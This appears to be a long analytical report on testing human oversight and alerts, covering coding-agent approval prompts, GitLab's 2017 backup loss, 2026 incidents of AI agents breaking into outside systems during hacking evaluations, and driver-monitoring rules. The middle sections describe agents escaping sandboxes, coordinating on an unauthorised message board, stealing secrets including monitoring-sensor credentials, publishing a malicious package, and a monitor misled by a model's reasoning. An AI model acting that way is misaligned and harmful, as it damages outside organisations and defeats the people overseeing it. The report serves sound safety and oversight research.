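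A classifier can also break down. In the setup where Anthropic's server reviews actions, Claude Code refuses an action if the server returns no verdict. This refusal is better than what happened in Madrid, where the takeoff warning failed silently and did not stop the pilots from continuing. It does not help when a working classifier wrongly approves an action, because the user then gets no prompt.

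Automatic review still relies on the user as a safeguard. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's system returns to manual approval. By then the user may have been away from the screen for an hour, and has to judge a command without having followed the work that led to it. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for plant operators summoned by an alarm.

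Some of these objections support having fewer, clearer prompts rather than none. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts show whether an action can be undone. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted it to check when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who inspected the exact code changes were also less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. That association does not show that displaying more detail would make other people more careful, and results from Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that more detail might mainly make them more confident.

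### Tests of the person who approves

A search of Anthropic's and OpenAI's web pages and of research papers on arXiv found no pre-release test of whether tired, hurried or habituated users would refuse a dangerous request from a coding agent. The search did not cover the pages of Cursor, GitHub or Google. OpenAI lists reviewer fatigue among its reasons for Auto-review. Before using the system internally, it measured how well the automatic reviewer performed, but it reports no comparable measurement for people.

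Anthropic ran its experiment after people were already relying on the prompts. It tested working prompts on people whose attention varied naturally, and the decline after 50 prompts suggests that some had stopped reading. Dissanayake and colleagues tested attentive users with a visible failure and with a silent defect, but they studied finished code, not permission requests. Tests of the classifiers measure the protection that remains when no prompt reaches the user, attentive or not. It is unknown whether either company privately tested any of the four conditions before release, and neither has published a test of how well people answer the few prompts that automatic review leaves them.

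## Late or missing alerts in software: GitLab in 2017 and AI agents in 2026

A user who approves an agent's actions one at a time is likely to be near the screen when a prompt appears. Much other software runs with nobody watching, and an alert is supposed to tell someone when it breaks. On 31 January 2017, GitLab, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, found that one of its alerts had not been reaching anyone.

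### How GitLab lost its backups

GitLab kept its users' data in a main database and a copy on a standby server. On the evening of January 31, 2017, the standby fell too far behind to catch up, so engineers had to empty it and copy everything across again. The copying tool printed nothing while it waited for the main server to start sending data. According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), this was normal, but the engineers on duty did not know that. One of them suspected that leftover files were causing the trouble and deleted the database directory on the main server instead of the standby. The engineer noticed and stopped the deletion, but only about 4.5 of roughly 300 gigabytes remained, as GitLab (2017) reported the next day.

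GitLab had several ways to recover from such a loss, but most of them failed.

| Way to recover | State that night |
|---|---|
| Standby server | Engineers had already emptied it |
| Daily database backup | The storage folder was empty |
| Daily disk snapshots | GitLab had never switched them on for its database servers, assuming that its other backups were sufficient |
| Copy made for testing | The scheduled copy was almost 24 hours old, but an engineer happened to have made another about six hours earlier |

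GitLab restored the six-hour-old copy. It estimated that it had permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The site was down for about 18 hours.

The daily backup had failed with an error because the backup program was version 9.2 and the database was version 9.6. GitLab's software chose the program's version by looking for database files on the machine where it was running. The backup ran on a different server with no such files, so the software defaulted to the older version.

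GitLab's servers sent an email alert whenever a scheduled job such as a backup failed, but the receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the authentication required by DMARC, a standard that helps block forged messages. GitLab's engineers misread the lack of backup alerts. They also misread the silence of the copying tool, which was silent because it was working normally.

### Making silence raise the alarm

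An ordinary failure alert works only if the failing job detects its own failure, the message gets through, and somebody reads it. If the message does not get through, the broken system looks exactly like a healthy one.

Engineers can reverse this by making the job send a signal every time it succeeds and having a separate program raise the alarm if the signal does not arrive. This is often called a heartbeat or a dead man's switch. GitLab made its backups every 24 hours, so a program that checked for a newest backup more than 26 hours old would have alerted an engineer about two hours after the first failure. It would have done this whether the cause was a wrong version, a full disk or a cancelled job.

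The program that checks for the signal can also break, which raises Bainbridge's question again of who notices a broken alarm. Two such programs can monitor each other from separate systems, but this does not help if both send their alerts through a mail server that rejects them.

A success signal can also be false. During the outage, one GitLab employee reported that the backups seemed to be producing files of only a few bytes. A program that checked only for a recent file would have accepted them. A restore drill is stricter because it loads the backup onto a spare machine and checks that the data is there. GitLab's current disaster recovery handbook describes an automated version for stored code, which restores a randomly chosen snapshot to a new disk and looks for recent changes (GitLab). Drills work best alongside a heartbeat. If a company relies only on a drill every 30 days, a backup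 that breaks at a random time will go unnoticed for 15 days on average.

Engineers can test a failure alert through fault injection, which means breaking something on purpose, preferably in a copy of the system. They then check that the right person receives the alert and acts on it. This is a seeded test of both the alert and the operator, whereas a restore drill does not show whether the alert works. A single deliberately failed backup would probably have exposed GitLab's problem, because all the emails were failing for the same reason. Detecting an alert that fails only one time in ten would take many more trials.

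Fault injection has its own difficulties. Staff who expect a drill are more attentive than usual, and frequent unannounced drills may lead staff to mistake a real emergency for a drill. Breaking things on purpose can also cause a real outage.

GitLab's plans after the outage included automatic monitoring of backups, automated restore tests and hourly snapshots. They did not include deliberately causing a backup failure to check whether anyone received the alert. GitLab also planned to appoint an owner for data durability, which may have been the most important change. It had not tested its backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

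### Break-ins during tests of AI agents

AI companies test how well their models can hack before deciding what safeguards to release them with. They run the models as agents in a sandbox and switch off the filters that would block hacking for customers. If an agent reaches a real system, the human safeguard is the staff who monitor the tests or respond to security alerts.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had broken into other organisations' systems during these tests.

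| Incident | When it happened | Alert to the AI company at the time | When the AI company knew | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | None reported during the break-in, but two in the weeks before | 20 July | 21 July |
| Three Anthropic incidents | From April | None reported | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | None reported | August | After 31 August |

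Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was the first organisation known to have noticed any of these break-ins. It announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, but it did not know that the attackers were OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's disclosure five days later led Anthropic to search its own records. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own incidents.

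The delays in the table do not show that an alert failed in each case. An alert may have sounded and had little effect, or none may have been set up.

### OpenAI's alerts and how staff responded

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI but did not investigate how the company had detected or responded to the attack. The account of its alerts therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

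That account lists four signs of trouble before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | None described |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that it did not need to stop |
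| 5 July | An alert sounded after heavy agent activity had brought down an internal server | Staff found that agents had gained administrator access, took the server offline and blocked the known weaknesses. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity involving internal accounts | Staff began stopping the test, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

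OpenAI's alerts therefore differed from GitLab's. On 27 June, staff received an alert, investigated it, and correctly identified the agents as the source. The safeguard failed later, when staff judged what the activity meant and what to do about it.

Tracing an alert to a hacking test may have reassured the responders, because such a test is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack. But they had also found that the agents were using an improvised message board and moving through the network via a shared server. Another team had seen agents on the internet a month earlier. OpenAI does not say whether the responders knew about this, but it does say that, as late as 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents had not grasped the significance of the message board.

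The 5 July alert might not have sounded if the agents had been less active. They had held administrator access since 26 June, but staff discovered this only while investigating the server's collapse.

Stopping the test on 27 June might not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents that attacked it came from later runs and used a different weakness. But it would have given OpenAI a reason to understand what had happened before starting more tests. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

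On 19 July the alert sounded at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents obtained credentials that they used to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to silence the tool, but the theft shows how activity that should set off an alert could also disable the alert.

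When the alert sounded, OpenAI had no sign of a link to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack on its systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, describes the same discovery. OpenAI's alert started the investigation, but information from Hugging Face helped establish what the agents had done.

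### Anthropic's tests had little live monitoring

Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither company knew about the open connection until late July.

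Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By the next day it had found three incidents. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In one incident, an outside defence partly worked. A model published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and PyPI's security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had run it. Anthropic does not describe any warning reaching its own staff as a result of the removal.

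No alert came, probably because Anthropic had not set one up for most of these tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but usually ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's accounts do not suggest that a live alert existed for these runs and failed, and they do not describe anyone whose job was to watch the runs as they happened.

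Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have given a live monitor plenty of time to work. An even simpler precaution would have been to try loading a public web page from inside the sandbox before each test. Like a deliberately failed backup, this check takes one attempt and does not depend on anyone noticing something unusual later.

Anthropic's first search of old transcripts also missed an incident from January. The company found this fourth incident in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed, while collecting material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and used a model to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged (Anthropic). This search found the four known incidents again, and no others as serious. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

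Anthropic may also have had a monitoring failure closer to GitLab's. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, mentions that a classifier had an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier. The gap affected the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks. If the classifier had stopped producing results when it should have been running, a heartbeat could have revealed the gap much sooner.

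### Faster alerts and a different default

OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Before July, this monitoring focused mainly on coding agents used inside the company, not on research tests. OpenAI is now extending it and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour.

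OpenAI now also expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. If staff had applied this rule to the alert of 19 July, they would have paused the test at about 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. The rule might have had less effect on 27 June. The responders had an explanation for that alert, because the test itself involved hacking, and they could have treated it as a false alarm.

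OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. This works like a heartbeat check on the operator, because the lack of a response triggers the safe action. Euro NCAP similarly rewards cars that slow down when a driver does not respond to a warning. As GitLab did, OpenAI also plans to assign responsibility, by specifying which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who can decide to stop a test.

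Anthropic built a classifier that checks actions in real time for attempts to escape a sandbox or use an unexpected internet connection. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. If the classifier recognises the attempt, containment no longer depends on how quickly that person responds. Anthropic has also asked its outside testers to run live monitoring and to verify before each test that the sandbox is sealed.

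### Testing the new alerts

Both companies have checked their monitors against records of the incidents. Anthropic's results vary with the type of monitor.

| Monitor | Result on the three incidents disclosed in July |
|---|---|
| New live monitors | Caught this kind of behaviour "reliably", according to Anthropic |
| Hacking filters used with a released model, Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
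| Auto mode classifiers from Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards | Caught two but missed the PyPI incident |

The PyPI miss is especially worrying. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. This mistaken argument accompanied the dangerous action and also misled the monitor, which raised no alert. The warning light in Parasuraman and colleagues' gauge experiment had a similar weakness. Anthropic is working to make this type of monitor harder to mislead.

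Three incidents also provide little evidence about future ones. A monitor that caught only 37 percent of such incidents would still have about a 5 percent chance of catching all three (0.37³). This calculation favors the monitor by treating the incidents as a random sample, since a company that knows what went wrong can design a monitor to catch those incidents.

OpenAI writes that its current monitoring, had it been running in July, would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. It also ran its automatic reviewer on records from the incident and found, in preliminary experiments, that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results are encouraging about detection but less informative about whether staff would have stopped the agents, because the tests had continued after two earlier alerts reached OpenAI's responders.

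Replaying an incident measures d from the earlier formula, the chance that the alert sounds in time, but not r, the chance that the person then does the right thing. Suppose a monitor catches 95 percent of escapes, and staff stop the agent after 60 percent of those alerts. A replay would show 95 percent, but the monitor and staff together would stop only 57 percent of escapes. Automatic blocking narrows this difference, but neither company relies on it everywhere.

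Evidence from both companies suggests that r can be low. OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use for too long.

False alerts could make this worse. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's tests from 8 July launched tens of thousands of agents. If a monitor wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000, staff would receive 30 false alerts for a batch of 30,000, and would have 30 minutes to prove each one false or pause the work. Staff who had just dismissed 29 alerts might not look closely at the thirtieth. Neither company's account of these changes gives a false alert rate for its new monitors.

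The two companies have gone further in testing their sandboxes with deliberate faults. Anthropic asks its partners to have a model try to escape before each evaluation, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. A planned escape would also be a good time to check that the monitor reacts and that somebody answers the alert, but Anthropic does not ask for this in its guidance. OpenAI is adding automated probes that regularly test its controls, and decoys called tripwires that set off an alert when an agent touches them. It has not reported results from either, or said whether the probes will test the people who answer the alerts.

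On-call staff are normally doing something else until an alert reaches them, so the most relevant tests are those of inattentive operators, both when alerts work and when they fail. GitLab did not regularly test its backups before the data loss, which was the first known test of what would happen if the alert failed. The published accounts of the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents describe no earlier test of how staff would respond to an escaping agent. OpenAI's alerts in June and July showed how its staff responded to real warnings, and Anthropic's incidents showed what could happen without any. Both companies have since reported testing whether their monitors detect such behaviour, but neither has reported an unannounced drill for the people who receive the alerts, though either may have run one privately.

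## What regulators require to be shown before release

OpenAI and Anthropic chose their own tests for the staff and alerts that guard against an escaping agent. Carmakers have less freedom in countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, where an authority must approve each type of vehicle. Aircraft makers also need approval, although certification did not expose Boeing's mistaken assumptions about 737 MAX pilots. By contrast, NHTSA began scrutinizing Autopilot's driver monitoring after crashes of cars that Tesla had already sold.

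*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets the UN's rules for partial (Level 2) driving automation. The original version, described here, came into force on 22 September 2024. It exempts steering functions approved under an older regulation unless the carmaker declares them part of a system covered by No 171, so a Level 2 car can be on sale without having met these rules.

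The regulation's introduction describes complacency, in which drivers trust a system more and supervise it less as it improves. It also states that driver monitoring detects only physical signs and cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind has wandered.

### How the car must judge its driver

The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. A driver counts as manually disengaged when she takes her hands off the wheel, and as visually disengaged when she looks away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The carmaker specifies those areas but cannot include the dashboard or instrument panel. Monitoring must at least track the direction of the driver's gaze, so a torque sensor alone, as in the 2020 Tesla Model 3, would not be enough.

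If the driver stays disengaged while the car is travelling above 10 km/h, the car must respond by the times shown here, counted from when she first looked away or let go of the wheel. Carmakers may have the car respond sooner or skip stages.

| Stage | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that she is watching the road |
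| Stronger request, with a sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Alert telling her to take control at once | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Car starts its response to an unresponsive driver | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

In the final stage, the car brings itself to a safe stop. If it can propose or start lane changes in normal use, it must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway when that is safe. Carmakers also need a way to keep the system off for the rest of the drive, at least after a driver has triggered more than one of these responses.

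At 130 km/h, a car covers about 180 metres in 5 seconds and 650 metres in 18 seconds. In the Tempe crash, a warning at the 5-second limit would have come roughly one second before impact. The limit is stricter than the 15 seconds IIHS allows but looser than Euro NCAP's 3 to 4 seconds.

Repeated glances away from the road are harder to regulate. A look back at the road can count as renewed attention if it lasts long enough for the situation, with a minimum of 0.2 seconds. If 0.2 seconds were enough, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 and never reach the limit. The regulation requires carmakers to have a strategy against this, such as demanding a longer look back, but does not cap the total time a driver may look away. Much therefore depends on the strategy the carmaker proposes and the authority accepts.

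Some of the rules protect the driver even when no warning reaches her. The car must have automatic emergency braking, and the partial automation must not switch it off, which rules out an arrangement like the one in Uber's test car. The automation can start only if the car can monitor the driver. If the car then temporarily cannot track her gaze, it must stay in its lane, but that provision sets no time limit. This avoids suddenly handing control to someone who may not be watching, but it also lets the car drive on while it cannot detect where she is looking.

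### What the approval tests cover

An authority approves a system based on the carmaker's documents and on tests on tracks and public roads. The carmaker must include evidence that its monitoring and warnings are effective, and the authority must check that they work in a number of scenarios. The regulation doesn't prescribe a study design or a minimum success rate for this evidence. An authority might accept a trial with distracted drivers, or only measurements of how soon the warning chime sounds.

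UNECE uses "shall" for requirements that a system must meet in every relevant test, such as the warning times. It uses "shall be designed to" where a performance test would be difficult or incomplete, as with the requirement that the driver stay engaged. In those cases, the authority mainly examines the design.

Carmakers must also have strategies to prevent overreliance. They demonstrate these by meeting the rules on driver information, monitoring and warnings, so a car can satisfy the requirement without anyone measuring how much its drivers rely on it.

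The authority must simulate a fault in at least one component and check how the system reacts, but the regulation forbids it to test several component faults at once. This limit keeps the work manageable, since a system with 50 components has 1,225 possible pairs. It also prevents the authority from testing a faulty forward camera together with a faulty driver-facing one, although those two faults together might cause a car to miss both a hazard and the driver's inattention. Because a distracted driver is not a faulty component, the authority could disable the driver-facing camera while a test driver looked away, but it does not have to.

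Other tests measure what the car can do alone. The carmaker declares the highest speed at which the system can avoid a collision without the driver's help. The authority then tests the car in situations such as a stationary car ahead, a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, or a stopped car revealed when the vehicle in front changes lanes. The person in the driver's seat is not allowed to correct the steering.

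These tests measure the protection that remains when the driver does nothing, so they help in judging the worst of the four conditions. But the carmaker chooses the speed it declares, and above that speed safety again depends on the driver.

The authority runs each basic test twice, and a third time if one of those runs fails, and the system passes if it succeeds twice. A system that avoided the collision 70 percent of the time would have about a 78 percent chance of passing (0.7² × (3 − 2 × 0.7)). The carmaker must also document a success rate of at least 90 percent, and that evidence probably matters more than the few runs an official watches.

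| Operator | Alert | What must happen before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive | Working | Where relevant, officials assess a fault-free car in real traffic |
| Attentive | Failed | Nothing specific, unless the authority picks part of the alert for its fault check |
| Inattentive | Working | The authority checks that the car detects disengagement and issues its warnings |
| Inattentive | Failed | No specific test of the combination, though the track tests show what the car does unaided |

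Like the consumer ratings, the required checks on inattention measure whether the alert sounds, not whether an ordinary driver then recovers in time.

After approval, carmakers must tell the authority about crashes that cause an injury needing medical help or set off an airbag, if the system was on at the time or in the five seconds before. They must also report every year how far cars have driven with the system active and how often it had to respond to an unresponsive driver. The required figures don't include earlier warnings or how drivers reacted to them. A drop in emergency responses could therefore wrongly suggest success, as the drop in escalated warnings did in the IIHS study of Autopilot.

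### Changes to the UN rules in 2026

The countries that vote on UN vehicle regulations adopted a new series of amendments to Regulation 171 in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also records that Norway's representative welcomed better driver monitoring when a UN working group discussed draft changes earlier. But he had reservations about allowing more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car, because these might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

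Another proposal would let cars stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs lists its main points). There is a reasonable case for fewer requests, because the IIHS volunteers quickly learned to dismiss them. But a driver with free hands can hold a phone more easily and may take longer to grab the wheel. The car would also lose one of its two ways of checking whether the driver is ready.

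Two more UN regulations cover the warnings themselves. The first, on systems that detect when a driver has looked away for too long, draws on European Commission rules from 2023. The second, on systems that detect signs of fatigue, draws on Commission rules from 2021. All 35 countries present voted for each regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) and *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

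The European Union noted before the March 2026 session that the new UN regulations would bind it and influence its own vehicle law. Common rules should make the warnings in different cars easier to compare.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for AI systems is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), it requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards.

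Requiring human oversight is easier than showing that it works. Gaube and colleagues observe that people often propose human oversight without specifying what it should involve, and researchers and practitioners struggle to evaluate it. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

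The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reached a similar view in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). It described an urgent need for standardised ways to measure whether overseers detect and correct errors. It therefore saw no adequate common measure for ordinary oversight. A standard test with inattentive overseers or silent alerts would go beyond such a measure.

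The EDPS also worried that overseers could make systems less safe by giving organisations an excuse not to test the automation properly. A company that expects people to catch the software's errors may release software that makes more of them. Testing the overseers would at least show how many errors they can catch.

### What the proposals would measure

The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of operators as well as software. Auditors would examine how much operators depend on automated decisions, whether they have time to intervene, and whether too many alerts are tiring them. Auditors would also check whether operators judge better when they record their own opinion before seeing the system's output.

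One of its examples shows how hard it is to measure dependence. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. As with approval prompts, that figure alone does not show how careful the officers were. Auditors would have to find cases where the system was wrong and check what the officers did.

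Experiments can deliberately give people wrong automated suggestions. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. In another study, with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more damage when they came with simple, readable explanations. Developers could run similar studies before release, and the results would include both attentive people who were misled and people who had stopped checking.

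For operators already at work, the EDPS suggests "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies or quick questions about what the system is doing. These would measure operators' attention over time and help keep them alert. The EDPS bases the idea on the false threats that airports insert into X-ray images, which it says prevent complacency. That claim is too strong, because laboratory evidence on whether the insertions improve detection is mixed.

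None of the measures in the EDPS paper involves switching off an alert to see how overseers manage without it. Checkpoints could be adapted to test this. For example, a hospital might plant a scan with a visible haemorrhage that the AI had not flagged and record whether the radiologist noticed it.

Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by its results. They define effective oversight as making harm less likely and less severe, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this:

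- In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence.
- In error detection, a person identifies faulty behaviour and decides whether to override the AI.
- In synergy, a person corrects the AI when it is wrong and trusts it when it is right, ideally until the two together outperform either alone.

The last of these matters for measurement because overseers can also introduce errors. Suppose an AI makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and an overseer catches 12 of them but wrongly overrides 15 correct decisions. A test that counted only the mistakes caught would score her at 60 percent. Yet wrong decisions would have risen from 20 to 23, because she missed eight and caused 15. If all the errors were equally harmful, the oversight would have made matters worse.

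Measuring harm directly is better in principle but difficult before release, because serious harm is usually rare. If it occurred once in 10,000 decisions, a trial of 1,000 decisions would probably contain no cases. Testing with planted errors is a practical substitute, provided that testers also count wrongful overrides.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish real-time oversight from oversight of the whole system and of legal compliance. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single AI report while a designer watches for a gradual decline in the system's accuracy. Testing the radiologist would not show how well the designer monitors the system, and the designer might be the only person with enough data to spot the decline.

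### When the overseer is attentive but does not intervene

Human oversight can fail even when people are attentive and alerts work, if their organisation discourages them from acting. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to change its decisions, but according to the EDPS they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

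The same paper cites an experiment by the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to reduce discrimination than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An attention test would not have detected this, because a person can read every recommendation carefully and still approve the unfair ones.

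In the earlier formula, s has to include willingness to act as well as the ability to understand. Participants may have more freedom in a laboratory than their employer would give them, so a realistic test would keep, or at least imitate, the workload, targets and consequences that operators face at work.

### Cost and realism

The main objection to requiring such tests is their cost. A planted error surprises a participant only once or twice before she starts looking for more, so a fair test needs many people. Dangerous products also need a simulator or a closed track, and each substantial update might require another round of testing.

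A small test can expose a very weak safeguard. Suppose a regulator requires at least 18 of 20 participants to catch a single planted error. If the true catch rate is only 50 percent, the safeguard has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of passing. The test is much worse at detecting moderate weakness, because a safeguard with a catch rate of 80 percent would pass about one time in five. Regulators could start with a small test to rule out the worst designs and reserve larger tests for products that could do the most harm.

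The objection that the tests are artificial is harder to answer. Participants often pay more attention than usual when they know someone is observing them, so if many still miss the error, that is strong evidence against the safeguard, while a good result is weaker evidence for it. But participants can also be less attentive in a test than in real work, as may have happened with Anthropic's paid testers, who had no project of their own to protect.

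Testers can reduce both problems by giving people realistic work, disguising the study's purpose and waiting until the task has become routine, but they cannot easily reproduce months of habit.

This is a reason to follow a test before release with measurements afterwards. Regulation 171 already requires annual reports, and authorities and carmakers can agree to include more information in them. The number of early warnings, how quickly drivers responded and how soon they looked away again would help show whether attention lasts once the car becomes familiar.

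## How driving differs from software

UN Regulation 171 sets deadlines, in seconds, for cars' warnings to drivers. Tests built around such deadlines may not suit a developer supervising a coding agent, because she can usually take her time and can often undo a bad decision. The two jobs differ in six ways that matter for testing, though several depend on how a company has set up its software.

### Seconds on the road

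Takeover time normally runs from the alert, or from the appearance of the hazard if there is no alert, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of automation at Level 2 or above. The studies reported 520 averages, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The mean at Level 2 alone was 2.14 seconds. An earlier review of 25 studies found a similar mean of 2.96 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.96 seconds.

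Individual drivers' takeover times vary by more than the standard deviation of 1.45 seconds, which measures only the variation between group averages. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, found that takeover times are skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average. It warns that a system designed for the average driver may leave these drivers too little time.

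Drivers take longest to resume control when they have no reason to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers to take over in calm conditions after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the automation. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Wang and Zhou (2026) in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. The longest time is close to the 27 seconds that Saghafian and colleagues cite for recovery from a secondary task. Drivers usually respond faster in an emergency. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the mean was 3.95 seconds when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high.

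The table converts these times into distance at a motorway speed of 74.7 mph, or 33.4 metres a second.

| Takeover time | Seconds | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest group average | 0.69 | 23 m |
| Mean at Level 2 | 2.14 | 71 m |
| Mean of all group averages | 2.72 | 91 m |
| Slowest group average | 19.79 | 661 m |
| Slowest driver in calm conditions | 25.7 | 858 m |

The driver still has to stop, which would take another 80 metres when braking at 7 metres per second squared (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). A driver with the mean takeover time of 2.72 seconds would therefore need about 171 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. At its original speed, the car would cover that distance in 5.1 seconds. In 50 of the 109 frontal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA timed, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds.

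Holding a phone or other device added an average of 1.33 seconds to takeover time, or 44 metres at this speed. Drivers took over about a second faster the second time. Most of the studies tested the same people in more than one condition, so their averages may understate how long a driver needs to take over at her first real failure.

### What takeover studies leave out

Estimates of how much an alert helps vary widely. In studies that directly compared takeovers with and without an alert, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control 0.58 seconds sooner with one. A review of 51 studies, *systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, linked alerts to 64.7 percent shorter takeover times.

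The average of 0.58 seconds may understate the benefit, because takeover averages leave out drivers who never responded. Suppose that, without an alert, seven drivers in ten respond after three seconds and the other three hit the obstacle. The average would be three seconds, the same as if all ten had responded in that time. A test of a silent alert therefore has to report how many people failed to respond as well as how quickly the others did.

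Such tests are uncommon. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without an alert, while 377 came from drivers who were doing something else when they had to take over. Researchers have therefore often tested inattentive drivers with a working alert, which carmakers rarely report doing. But nearly all of these studies used simulators, where a slow response hurts nobody. *Towards computational simulations of behavior during automated driving take-overs* (McDonald, Alambeigi and colleagues) lists silent failures among the factors that significantly affect takeover time.

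A quick response can also be unsafe. Wang and Zhou studied takeovers on real roads, including 2,031 in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the automation switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. The review of 51 studies linked shorter takeover times to harsher manoeuvres and moderately more crashes, perhaps because drivers respond fastest when they are already in danger.

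### Time to review code

A developer reviewing a command or a pull request doesn't face a physical deadline as a driver does. The agent can wait at an approval prompt, and a pull request can stay open until somebody reads it. The developer's workload limits the time available for review. In OpenAI's illustrative count of 10,000 agent actions, 720 would have needed manual approval, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take six hours.

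Employers can tighten this limit unintentionally, as happened at the company where reviewers' average load roughly doubled. A test that gives a participant one request and unlimited time would therefore miss much of the difficulty. A more realistic test would give her a normal day's requests along with her other work.

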